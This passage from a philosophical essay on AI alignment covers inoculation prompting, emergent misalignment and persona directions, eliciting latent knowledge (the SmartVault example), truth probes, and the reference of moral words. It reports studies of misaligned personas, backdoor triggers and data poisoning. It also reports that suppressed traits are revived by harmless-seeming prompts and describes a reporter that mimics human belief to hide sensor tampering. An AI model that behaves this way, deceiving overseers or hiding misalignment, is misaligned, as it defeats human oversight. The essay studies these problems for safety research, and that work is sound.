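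For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues trained models with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This sharply reduced harmful answers for three different datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, the rate of harmful answers fell from roughly 20 to 3 percent for GPT-4.1-mini. The instruction has to describe the trait. A similar one that said only that the model writes code for users, without mentioning errors, gave no protection. After the researchers taught a model that someone called Bob speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation against speaking Spanish.

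The teaching requests in the original experiment probably work the same way, because they also explain the insecure code during training and are absent in ordinary use.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, applied the method to a false correlation much like the one between lions and deserts. Restaurant reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data but low ratings in the test data. When the training prompts included an instruction to rate such reviews higher, the model recovered most of the accuracy lost to the correlation. Instructions that mentioned a different concept did much worse.

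Wichers and colleagues also found that an instruction usually inoculates better if it produces the unwanted behavior more strongly before training, which gives engineers a way to choose instructions. Small changes in wording can still matter, and in a test on excessive agreement with users, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked far better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

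The suppressed trait often remains in the model. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction. Harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", then brought back misaligned answers, but they had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The same group tried to inoculate against a dataset in which 90 answers match Hitler's biography. When asked its name in a certain format, the model trained without inoculation identified itself as Hitler in 31 percent of replies. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training largely suppressed this in nine of ten runs. But giving the trained models the same instruction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent, and the instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought back the persona in some of them.

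Inoculation therefore replaces one ambiguity with another. The training examples now fit the rule "show this trait in contexts like this one", but the rule does not specify which contexts are alike. An instruction and its opposite, for example, share most of their words but mean very different things to a person. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that prompts which revive the behavior more strongly also produce internal activity closer to that of the inoculation context. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that the behavior leaked even when an invented word marked the training context, and that ordinary English synonyms for that word often revived the behavior.

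Two changes to the training data seem to reduce misalignment. In an experiment on deliberately false answers to trivia questions, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on its own replies instead of another model's, and misalignment under the original instruction fell from 21.6 to 11.6 percent. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on replies that included written reasoning lowered it from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. Anthropic reported better results in its own training, where inoculation cut misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, possibly because that training has both properties.

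### Choosing among concepts the model already has

A language model's earlier training supplies many of the candidate concepts (step 3), because the model already represents malicious speakers, careless speakers and teachers. Fine-tuning then selects among these concepts. Unlike training with several output heads, the methods here return a single answer to each prompt, so they do not show whether two concepts fitted the examples equally well.

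Concept ablation and inoculation both require someone to know which concept to exclude. This is a serious limitation, because emergent misalignment surprised the researchers who discovered it. Nobody would have written an inoculation prompt against malice for a dataset of Python code. Partial knowledge is sometimes enough. Tan and colleagues trained a model to misbehave only when a secret marker appeared, and neutralized the marker with an instruction that mentioned "an unusual token" without saying which, though they still had to know that some trigger existed.

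Excluding a concept also does little to determine what replaces it. If engineers stop the lion classifier from using deserts, it might learn to recognize lions, or it might rely on the warm colors of the photographs. The model adopts the best remaining candidate, which is how misalignment could return through other features in Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment. Neither method starts from a positive description of the intended concept, so neither provides a way to check whether the adopted concept is close enough to it.

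### Is the direction really malice?

Even if a person knows which concept to exclude, they might remove a direction that represents only an accompanying feature. For example, if harmful answers tend to be blunt, a direction that represents bluntness would also become more active in a misaligned model. Ustaomeroglu and Qu guard against this by testing whether each feature causes misalignment. They keep a feature only if pushing it one way makes the original model misaligned and pushing it the other way improves the misaligned model.

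Nadaf ran a more detailed test on Qwen2.5-14B and found the directions before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same reply twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Since the reply was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected only the description of the speaker. Four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, gave largely the same few directions.

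We can treat these directions as a candidate for "the malicious persona" and check them against some platitudes about what such a persona should do. We chose the platitudes ourselves.

| Platitude | Nadaf's evidence | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding it makes the model harmful on many subjects | Up to 45.4% misaligned answers; none from a random direction | Yes |
| A model trained without it does not become misaligned | 27.7% fell to 0.0%; removing random directions left 27.5% | Yes |
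| Removing it later stops the harmful answers | Misalignment fell by only 36% | Partly |
| It differs from writing style and subject matter | 82% lies outside the style directions and 90% outside the topic ones | Mostly |
| Removing it leaves other abilities intact | The model no longer learned the narrow bad advice at all | Not shown |

A feature that merely accompanied misalignment would probably fail the first two rows, so there is good reason to think the directions are at least a near-realizer. It is less clear what they are nearest to. The prompts contrasted recklessness with care, and a reckless adviser may not wish anyone harm. "Malicious speaker", "reckless speaker" and "bad character of any kind" could all fit the first four rows about equally well.

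The last row could separate them, but the evidence there is hard to interpret. The narrow task was to give bad advice, and Nadaf scored it on the same alignment scale as the harmful answers, so anything that improved alignment everywhere would also lower the score on the narrow task. In a related experiment, Nadaf kept a set of weights associated with misalignment fixed during training. The model's score for portraying a competent villain on request fell from 9.31 to 3.50, but it was 9.56 when randomly chosen weights were fixed instead. The weights associated with misalignment may support the portrayal of bad characters in general, an ability a novelist would want the model to keep. Nadaf did not give the villain test to the model trained without the persona directions, so it is still unknown what the model lost when they were removed.

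## Eliciting latent knowledge as translation

Nadaf could test a candidate for the malicious persona because people recognize a harmful answer when they read one. In other cases, nobody can tell from an AI system's output whether things are as they seem, even though the system's calculations contain that information. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem of extracting it.

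### The diamond in the vault

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many anti-theft devices for people to operate well, so an AI system operates them. The system's predictor takes the video so far and a possible plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out a plan whose video was rated highly.

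Some plans would replace the diamond with a copy, or put a picture of it in front of the camera. Their predicted videos look perfect, so they get high ratings. But to predict such a video correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the picture in front of the lens. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to add a second program, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" This question is narrower than the diamond maximizer's problem, which required recognizing diamonds anywhere in the universe.

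### Two reporters with perfect scores

Christiano and colleagues make the problem concrete by supposing that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayesian network of causes and effects. The two networks can have quite different variables. A person's network might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor's network might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

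A direct translator calculates the person's variables from the predictor's. To find the diamond, it looks through the points in space until it comes to the one with the diamond, then gives the matching value. A human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. If z is the predictor's internal state and v(z) is the part of it that describes the actions and the video, then

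direct translator: answer = f(z)

human simulator: answer = g(v(z))

where f is the translation and g is human reasoning from what people can observe.

Engineers can train the reporter only on cases where people are confident of the answer, such as when a weak AI was operating the vault and its tricks were obvious. The table shows three cases of this kind and one that is too hard for people to judge.

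| What happens | What the video shows | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and tapes a photo of it over the lens | The diamond, with tape at the edges | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless fake | The diamond | No | No | Yes | No |

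Both reporters match every training answer, so their loss is identical and training could produce either. The lions and huskies posed the same difficulty, but a person could resolve it by labeling one lion in the snow. Here, the reporters differ on a case that people get wrong. A person labeling it would probably answer "yes", and the human simulator would then fit the labels better than the direct translator.

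Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where it fails. They reject a method after one plausible failure because they want one that works however the predictor works internally. Their counterexamples therefore don't show that a method would fail on a real system. Christiano estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that the problem has a solution that works even in the worst case.

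### When the person's variables disappear

One proposal is to improve people's understanding before they label data. A computer would search for the change to their model of the world that most improves their predictions. They would adopt the change, operate the vault, and label the results. Their labels would then cover tricks that ordinary people would miss.

The breaker replies that the best predictive model may have no variables for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video but could no longer say what had happened to the diamond, because they would have lost what Lewis calls their old terms. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for our universe from the aliens who simulate it. With enough study we might find the people and chairs in the code, and the right match might be obvious when we saw it. But Christiano and colleagues want to know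 how we would recognize it, which was the original problem.

Another proposal is to penalize complicated reporters. A human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator only has to locate a few concepts, so the translator may be simpler. This holds if the predictor's model is close to ours. If it is much more detailed, the translator can become more complex than the simulator.

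The report illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three simple rules. The predictor models every cell. The human observers see only how many cells are alive in each large block, and they explain these counts with a short list of objects, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally. A direct translator has to store the exact pattern of cells for each object, while a human simulator needs only the observers' rules about how objects behave.

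Suppose those rules take 10,000 bits to write down. The pattern for a small object takes far fewer, so the penalty favors the translator. But if one of the objects fills a 300-by-300 square of cells in no regular arrangement, its pattern takes 90,000 bits. The observers still see a single object that moves in a certain way, so their rules barely grow, and the penalty now favors the simulator.

De Blanc's rule for translating between models is open to a similar objection. Suppose a thief has tampered with the sensors so that state X looks to people exactly like state Y. Christiano and colleagues point out that the best translation under this rule maps X to Y, because that reproduces everything the human model predicts.

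### A description of diamond in terms of quarks

A third proposal is very close to Lewis's method. If the predictor reasons about quarks, a person could say that diamond is some unknown configuration of quarks that is rare, occurs in the earth's mantle, and is hard and sparkly. A computer would then search for a function of the quark variables that fits this description. A few facts may be enough to pick out diamond, and people's other beliefs about diamonds can then be used to check the result. The reporter also has a shorter description, which helps with the problem of the 300-by-300 object.

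This is a Ramsey sentence combined with a search. According to Christiano and colleagues, the main difficulty is specifying the range of functions so that it excludes the human simulator. This is difficult because the simulator fits human descriptions so well. People believe that diamonds are hard, so a simulated person will report that they are. If a common belief about diamonds is false, the simulator will repeat it, but the direct translator won't. The simulator is therefore a perfect realizer when judged by how many platitudes come out true, while the direct translator is only a near-realizer.

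The search can map "diamond", "mantle" and "hard" all at once onto what people would believe, and Putnam's argument relied on the same freedom. A penalty on complexity can build in Lewis's preference for natural candidates, but in the Game of Life it can favor the wrong candidate.

### Chairs, miasma and strawberries

Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what the translating functions should do, or even why such functions should exist. They limit themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, where a method fails only if the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question people already understand. They describe Armstrong's model splintering as the other half of the problem and set it aside. But they do discuss what a reporter should do when a human concept has no clear counterpart in the predictor's model.

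Suppose the predictor describes the world as constantly changing fields, and someone asks whether this is the chair they sat on a minute ago. The reporter should say yes, even though the predictor's description contains no lasting objects. But if someone secretly swapped the chair for an identical one, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing has happened to it" would be false. The answer depends on *why* the chair looks the same, which the predictor can represent without having our concept of a chair.

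In a second example, the predictor's model contains flu viruses, but the people believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. Ten guests fall ill after a party. Christiano and colleagues would want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern that people attribute to miasma. If a terrorist had instead poisoned everyone on the guest list, the reporter should not blame miasma, because the resemblance to an outbreak would be a coincidence.

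This is best-fit reference with no minimum degree of fit. The virus fits the platitude that miasma makes people in the same room ill, but not the platitudes that it comes from rotting matter and that people can smell it. Lewis could reasonably say that "miasma" names nothing, as he did with "phlogiston". The answer also matters in practice, because a host who hears that there was miasma at the party might clear the drains and invite the same guests back the next day. Christiano and colleagues say they would never treat such a case as a compelling counterexample, because the human concept is too poor to determine the right answer.

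The third example is an AI system that makes a strawberry from scratch. It may be unclear whether the object on the plate counts as a strawberry, but people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry came from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant, and so on back to a time before the system did anything unusual. The manufactured one has a very different history, which the reporter can reveal without classifying the object.

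The hope in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is that clear cases are enough for safety. A system that keeps people alive and well, and leaves them to settle the harder questions later, doesn't need to rule on borderline cases. If a plan would make it unclear whether anyone is still alive, that is reason enough to reject it.

### Extending the answers again and again

There is an argument that even this modest hope is too ambitious. Suppose we had an automatic method for producing reporters from a limited set of easy cases, and it was guaranteed to be both safe and useful. Safe means that a reporter never answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and useful means that it correctly answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

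We could then add the new case to the easy set and run the method again. If E₀ is the original set, this gives a growing series

E₀ ⊂ E₁ ⊂ E₂ ⊂ ...

As long as we can keep finding predictors that contain the necessary information, the series can stop only when no "yes" cases are left to find. We would then have the right answer to every case. (With infinitely many cases it might never get that far, since each round could add just one.)

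But how we should extend a concept to strange cases often depends on what we want it for. Suppose a paragliding club distinguishes licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and a very experienced pilot arrives from a country with different rules. How the club should classify the pilot depends on whether its concern is safety or the law, so the facts about the pilot aren't enough to settle the question.

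In a more extreme example, a proposed surgery would turn a pet dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work perfectly, but the dog would starve because it could no longer digest any food on earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, is as good as the original. A system apparently has to know what people value in dogs and diamonds to know that mirroring matters for "healthy dog" but not for "diamond in the vault". Yet the easy set contained only answers to plain factual questions, so it is unclear where the information about values came from.

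One reply is that the argument's assumptions already determine how the concept extends. It assumes that every case has a true answer and that the method is certain never to cross the line between "yes" and "no". I think this reply is right about the logic, but it doesn't explain what could guarantee that the method never crosses that line. The labels alone can't, since the human simulator fits them too. The guarantee would have to come from the design of the method or from the predictor, which may have learned a good deal about what people value by watching them.

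Another reply is that the true function need not cover every case. A reporter could answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and the system could carry out only plans that get a clear "yes". We can make sure that nobody is burning in a volcano without first deciding which arrangements of molecules count as people. The original argument also seems to shift from questions that have objective answers to cases where the concept itself is in doubt. The puzzle about values arises only if we include those doubtful cases, and we had no reason to expect the guarantees to hold for them.

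The mirror-image dog is still a problem for the second reply, because the reporter has to recognize that the case is unclear. A person who had never heard of mirror-image molecules would examine the dog and call it healthy. They could avoid the mistake by asking whether the dog will be able to eat, which has a plain factual answer, but only if they thought to ask. The argument therefore shows that a safe reporter needs to detect where a concept stops applying clearly, and the easy answers may contain little information about that. It does not rule out that a few easy answers could sometimes be enough.

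### Alice and Bob

Researchers have studied a simpler version of the problem in language models. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" did. In one of their 12 tasks, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62.

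Mallen and colleagues then trained linear probes on the models' internal activity from Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activity by a weight and adds up the results, and a high total means "true". Mallen and colleagues noted that a probe that predicts Alice's answers could be detecting either the correct answer or whatever the model is about to output, and testing on Bob's prompts distinguishes these two possibilities.

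The usual score for a probe is the probability that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. On Bob's prompts, with questions harder than any in training, the best method scored 0.79. A probe that had learned Bob's answers scored 0.53, and one trained on the correct answers to Alice's hard questions scored 0.87, so the method closed about three quarters of the gap between them. Probes in the network's middle layers usually tracked the truth, while those in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

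One method used almost no labels. It searched for a direction that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to one, which is a platitude about truth. It closed 54 percent of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 percent when trained on all the questions. A consistent person's beliefs also satisfy this platitude, so it could not rule out a human simulator.

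These results were encouraging, but the test was easier than the vault problem. Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that the models learned in light extra training, after they had learned the facts. Since the models had learned from human writing, they probably represented cities and sums much as people do.

### Do truth probes generalize?

Later studies tested whether a probe that works on one kind of statement works on others. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France". In a Llama model with 32 layers, the probes were almost perfect from layer 4. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0 because they classified true sentences as false and vice versa.

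A probe that detected whether the city and the country belong together would behave this way. In sentences without "not", that feature always accompanies truth, as grass accompanied the cows. In the middle layers, the same training produced probes that handled sentences both with and without "not". For arithmetic, probes could read truth only in later layers, and they generalized worse as the number of steps in a problem grew. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) had suggested that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the type of probe. Poulis and colleagues found that it also depends on the layer being probed.

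Other evidence points to several kinds of truth direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes for one task transferred poorly to others, and the directions for different tasks had almost nothing in common. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth, including definitions, logic and facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other four. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise.

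Of these tests, sycophancy is the most like the vault example, because the model's output follows what a person believes. Training a raw language model to be a chat assistant seems to make detection harder. Probes trained on other kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the raw model and 0.62 in the assistant.

When Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all the kinds of statement together, it did well on every kind. So a general direction exists, although the narrower training failed to find it, and poor transfer doesn't prove that there is no such direction. This result is less useful for the vault, because training the general probe required labeled examples of sycophantic lies, and nobody can label the thefts that fool everyone. Ying and colleagues also warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss new kinds of deception.

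It is also unclear whether the model uses the general direction. Pushing a smaller model's activity along most of the specialized directions made the model slightly more confident in correct answers to factual questions, but pushing it along the general direction made the model slightly less confident. The general direction may be a mixture of specialized ones that happens to be useful for reading the model's activity.

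*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a workaround for the missing labels. Engineers train a model under several levels of oversight, from weak to strong, and indicate the level each time. When they use the model, they ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. No training label came from an ideal evaluator, so the model has to extrapolate from the levels it was trained on. It might extrapolate to an evaluator who knows what happened in the vault, or to one who only studies the video very carefully.

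### A tie in the evidence

Compared with Lewis's search, the vault problem has many candidates (step 3), since any function of the predictor's internal state could be a translation. Agreement with human answers measures fit (step 4), and the direct translator and the human simulator tie on this measure. This tie differs from the one between rest mass and relativistic mass. Newtonian physicists had no opinion about which quantity they meant, but the vault's owner means the diamond and would reject the suggestion that "the diamond is there" might mean "it looks as if the diamond is there".

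The owner accepts a platitude that separates the two, namely that a diamond can be gone even when everyone believes it is there. Nobody can truthfully label an individual case "the diamond is gone, but I believe it is there", so a reporter trained only on labels gets no example of it. Lewis's method starts from general statements, so it could use the platitude.

Christiano and colleagues' practical advice relies on something similar. If they had to act now, they would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and reject a plan if even one reported tampering. They reason that a reporter that goes wrong in a new situation will most likely say what a person would have said, so a lone alarming report should be believed. Daniels and colleagues used a related assumption to choose between their two heads. But Christiano and colleagues add that this reasoning fails if engineers train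 the reporters to differ for the sake of it, as DivDis and D-BAT do. A reporter trained that way could report a theft from a vault that nobody had entered.

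## Applying the methods to moral words

The owner of the vault knows what a diamond is, though a machine might learn something else from the owner's answers. With a word like "good", the people giving the instruction may themselves be unsure where the word applies, and they often disagree about cases they all understand. Jackson and Pettit still thought Lewis's method would work for moral terms, so these words are a fair test of the technical methods too.

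### Honor, gender and happiness

Armstrong imagines three programmers. Homer builds an AI system from ancient Greek machinery and tells it to increase people's honor. Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor, finishes his mechanical computer and tells it to protect women. A modern programmer tells a superintelligent system to increase human happiness. In a set of slides, Armstrong presents these concerns as the past, present and future of morality. He thinks honor has already splintered, gender is splintering, and happiness probably will splinter.

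People in an honor culture would probably have said that honor was one definite thing. We now distinguish reputation, chastity, vengeance, keeping one's word and personal integrity, and these can conflict. A man who refuses a duel on principle might keep his integrity but lose his reputation. We could define honor as behaving the way one's society expects, but then honor would be different in every society.

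In middle-class England before 1870, if you knew that someone wore dresses, you could be almost certain that they could not vote and, if married, could not own property. By the 1960s people could still sort one another roughly into two genders, but they could infer much less from a person's gender. A Victorian machine built to protect women might have acted to keep all the old features together, including the ones women wanted to be rid of.

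A happy person today usually has friends, good health, some freedom and worthwhile things to do. They are also made of carbon and have a continuous stream of experience. Armstrong is confident that the carbon doesn't matter, but he thinks there is no answer yet to whether a being without continuous experience or a sense of identity could be happy. People will have to choose which of these features a being needs to count as happy. Some choices are clearly worse than others, since neither a statue of a happy person nor a story about one should count.

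He therefore separates two kinds of ambiguity. Sometimes people have a definite preference that they haven't fully described, and further questions will reveal it. At other times the preference itself is underdefined, so more questions won't be enough. His slides give the example of a Croatian in the 1980s who was both a communist and a Yugoslav nationalist. Within a few years Croatia had left Yugoslavia and fought a war over leaving. If someone had asked this person in 1985 which loyalty came first, there might have been no right answer.

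For important values, Armstrong suggests applying a cautious, lowest-score rule more strictly as the world becomes less familiar. A system could learn "avoid slavery" from simple examples and treat it at first as a loose requirement. In a very unfamiliar world, it would reject plans that look like slavery on even one reasonable reading, without needing to know what slavery really is.

### Discovered or chosen?

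Armstrong thinks his methods suit both moral realists, who hope to discover a moral theory, and anti-realists, who hope to construct one. The two groups would still disagree about what the methods do. A realist could say there is already a best candidate for "happiness" or "good", just as water was H₂O before any chemist knew it.

Lewis's idea that some referents are more natural than others supports this reply. In a dissertation on metaethics, Dunaway uses the related notion of what is metaphysically fundamental to explain realism and reference in ethics. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) discusses the philosopher Timothy Williamson's reply to Sharon Street about two communities that evaluate things differently. Williamson replies that both communities may be expressing truths that don't depend on anyone's mind, and that one community's terms may be more natural than the other's.

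Robinson, in *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, doubts that moral words have enough to fix their reference. Someone who thinks nothing burns under water is wrong, since magnesium does, but they are still talking about water, because there is a natural kind that everyone intends the word to name. Robinson calls such words anchored. "Marriage" is less firmly anchored. A colleague of his saw two brothers marry one woman in northern China. English speakers can call this a wedding, but they argue about whether other arrangements are real marriages.

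Jackson handles moral disagreement by taking moral words to refer to whatever best fits mature folk morality, the theory people would reach after enough debate and critical reflection. He expects them to converge on one theory. If they don't, he accepts that different moral communities will mean different things by "right".

Robinson objects that this misdescribes moral arguments. When two people argue about euthanasia, they don't seem to be talking past each other, as they would if one meant a river bank and the other a savings bank. And since nobody knows which future community they belong to, nobody could tell which of their present arguments were genuine. An AI system that learned "right" from two such people likewise couldn't tell whether they shared one concept and made some mistakes in applying it, or used two different concepts.

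*Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* accepts Williamson's reply as far as it goes, but holds that the real problem is about action, not reference. Suppose we learned that "good" in our language names a very natural property, and that the neighbors' word names a different one. We could still ask which of the two to pursue. In *Metaethics and the conceptual ethics of normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett separate the question of what our normative words are about from the question of which concepts we should use. Best-fit reference answers at most the first question. So even if the realist is right that "happiness" already has a best candidate, Armstrong may be right that we still have a choice to make.

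### Is a chimpanzee a person?

In practice, a method that answers one of these questions can easily answer the other without anyone noticing. Arbital's example is whether a chimpanzee is a person, in the sense of something we should care about a great deal. People used to apply "person" to whole human minds, then learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Chimpanzees plan and feel empathy, but they have smaller frontal cortexes and no recursive language, in which one clause can contain another.

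Suppose we now redefine "person" in terms of such parts. The table shows four possible definitions and what each implies.

| Definition of a person | Typical adult | Newborn | Stone | Chimpanzee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and feels empathy | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Uses recursive language | Yes | No | No | No |
| Has a human brain | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Can suffer | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

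If adults and newborns are labeled as persons and stones are labeled as non-persons, the first two definitions fail and the last two tie. A score that favored simplicity might break the tie, and the result would determine whether chimpanzees have a serious moral claim, even though the facts about chimpanzees are the same either way. The diamond maximizer faced a similar tie over carbon-14, but a mistake there would have made very little difference to it.

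Väyrynen makes a similar point about philosophical theories. He argues that some accounts of how normative words get their reference commit their supporters to particular moral conclusions, although most philosophers treat the reference of these words and morality itself as independent subjects. The weights in a scoring rule are in effect an account of this kind.

### Rescuing "right"

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* comes close to carrying out Lewis's search by hand for the word "right". It begins with intuitions that an account of the word should preserve. People can be mistaken about what is right, and something can be wrong even if nobody knows it. If a pill made you think murder was right, murder would still be wrong. We may be confused about what is good, but we can be fairly sure it is not "as many paperclips as possible".

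One candidate for what "right" refers to is a basic, irreducible property of certain acts. Arbital rejects it on the grounds that no such properties exist, and that we would have no obvious reason to care about them if they did. The best-fitting candidate is a complicated logical function that takes a description of the world and returns what we would conclude if we knew more, considered more arguments and understood ourselves better.

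Arbital compares this to counting apples. There can be six apples on a table even though no apple has a "6" attached to it and everyone thinks there are five. Taking a pill that changes your count doesn't change the number of apples. In the same way, your actual mind determines which function "right" names for you, and imagining that you had a different mind doesn't change that function. This deals with a shortcoming of Lewis's own candidate for "value", which depended on dispositions that could have been different.

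Many people feel that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone who makes no mistake. Arbital gives up this intuition, because a machine that only wants paperclips could understand every argument and go on making paperclips. Lewis allows this kind of correction. But the function belongs to one person at one time, so two people's functions may differ, and then Robinson's problem about genuine disagreement arises again.

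As with caloric, the result also depends on which beliefs the theory starts with. Suppose someone thinks "good" means "what God wants" and then stops believing in God. They could look for the nearest thing to a god, but Arbital again favors going back to their earlier feelings. By contrast, someone who believes in private property and learns that property is made of atoms, and that their body constantly exchanges atoms with the air, can keep the belief with small changes, because it never rested on a factual mistake.

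Going back too far is also a problem. Arbital notes that Christian theology seems to have helped people develop explicit opposition to slavery. A method that discarded every moral belief with a false premise in its history might discard this opposition, even for people who no longer accept the theology and are certain that slavery is wrong.

### Metaethical.AI

June Ku, who had worked on metaethics before turning to AI, tried to write such a search as a program. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces the project, Metaethical.AI. The program specifies a goal but is far too demanding to run, because it assumes unlimited computing power and takes as input a complete low-level causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it.

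It first interprets each brain as a decision algorithm, with beliefs held to various degrees and preferences that lead to actions. Many algorithms might fit one brain, and *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* lists criteria for choosing the best one.

- It has to match the brain's causal structure. If s is a brain state, b is the step the brain takes next, a is the algorithm's step, and f translates brain states into beliefs and preferences, then f(b(s)) = a(f(s)). Letting the brain run and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.
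- It should compress the brain's behavior, so that a short description covers a great deal of what the brain does.
- Its beliefs should obey the rules of probability, and its choices should serve its preferences.
- It should explain as much of the brain as possible.

The third criterion is a principle of charity, because it favors interpretations on which people make sense. In a discussion of consciousness, Ku argues that we need a compelling reason to interpret people as saying false things nearly all the time if we can instead interpret them as often speaking the truth with some mistakes. This argument for charity also supports near-realizers.

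The program then works out what the brain's symbols refer to. The simplest refer to the person's own sensory states. Others refer by description, for example to "the cause of this and that sensory state". Ku calls the approach neo-descriptivist, and sensory states serve as its old terms.

Besides preferences about what to do, people have standards for deciding what to value and how to decide, and moral words depend on these standards too. For example, someone may want revenge but also think that nobody should settle their values while angry. Ku calls these standards higher-order preferences. A person's rational values are the ones they would reach by satisfying these standards better. To find them, the program simulates every way the person might develop. It gives more weight to versions of the person that satisfy the standards better, have values that changed little for any other reason,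 and are more likely to occur. It combines the values of these versions, and then combines the results for different people.

One reader asked how the program could tell a distortion from a legitimate change, since what is a bias for one person may be a matter of taste for another. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's higher-order standards. The definition is clear, but it depends heavily on identifying those standards correctly.

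In the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical AI with Questions from Stuart*, a reader worried that people compete for status by showing moral certainty, and may want to protect their views from reflection. Ku replied that status-seeking is a bias, and that the program follows only correct reasoning from a person's standards. This answer works if the wish not to reflect conflicts with a deeper standard, but it is less clear what the program should do with someone whose deepest standard is never to question a certain text.

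Another commenter pointed out that the same thermostat switch can control a heater or an air conditioner, so we can't tell from the switch alone what temperature the thermostat tends to produce. The commenter argued that brains are similar, and that what people value depends partly on their surroundings. Ku replied that a brain's own reasoning can justify treating its symbols as descriptions of outside causes, and that these descriptions then determine what the symbols refer to in a given world. The commenter agreed, but asked for whom this would be the better explanation, since a being that could predict every particle in a brain would not need to mention beliefs or desires. The commenter would want to tell such a being to interpret people by their own standards.

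There is also a gap where the diamond maximizer got stuck. Ku said that the first version assumes the ontology of the world as given. A reader pointed out that the compromise between people depends on which outcomes count as the same in the ontology, so this assumption can affect the moral result. Ku has suggested checking whether our concept of "ought" matches the programmed theory, and perhaps letting the system revise the theory. Both would be useful, but somebody would have to specify how close the match must be.

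### A worked example for "good"

Suppose a clinic tells an AI system to spend its budget on whatever does the most good. The staff accept four platitudes.

- (a) Motivation: people who judge that an act would do good usually have some inclination to do it.
- (b) Impartiality: it makes no difference who receives a benefit if their circumstances are the same.
- (c) Welfare: other things being equal, it is good to make anyone healthier or happier.
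- (d) Objectivity: every rational being has a reason to do what is good, whatever it happens to want.

Suppose also that (d) is false because nothing gives every rational being such a reason. The table compares three candidates, assuming that the staff care about all three.

| Candidate | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Welfare, with gains to the very ill counting double | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
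| Welfare of the staff's friends and families | Yes | No | No | No |

**Step 1 is to state the theory.** A language model could draft a list of platitudes, since it has learned from a great deal of moral talk, but someone would still have to decide which ones matter. Robinson warns that people often assert truisms that play little part in how they apply a word, and the claim that morality is objective might be one of these. Tisthammer (2026), in *Folk Moral Semantics, Moral Naturalism, and Moral Descriptivism*, argues that whether morality belongs entirely to the natural world depends partly on what we mean by "morality", so the list could greatly affect the answer. Ku's program would look for the relevant standards in the staff's brains.

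**Step 2 is to fix the old terms.** "Healthier" may be a natural latent, because many separate signs reveal a person's health. The sensor readings that de Blanc holds fixed would be too limited a vocabulary to state these platitudes. "Anyone" is harder to fix, since its range depends on who counts as a person.

**Step 3, generate candidates.** DivDis or ACE could train several classifiers on the staff's past decisions. These methods would separate the first two candidates only if the two disagree on some of the unlabeled cases.

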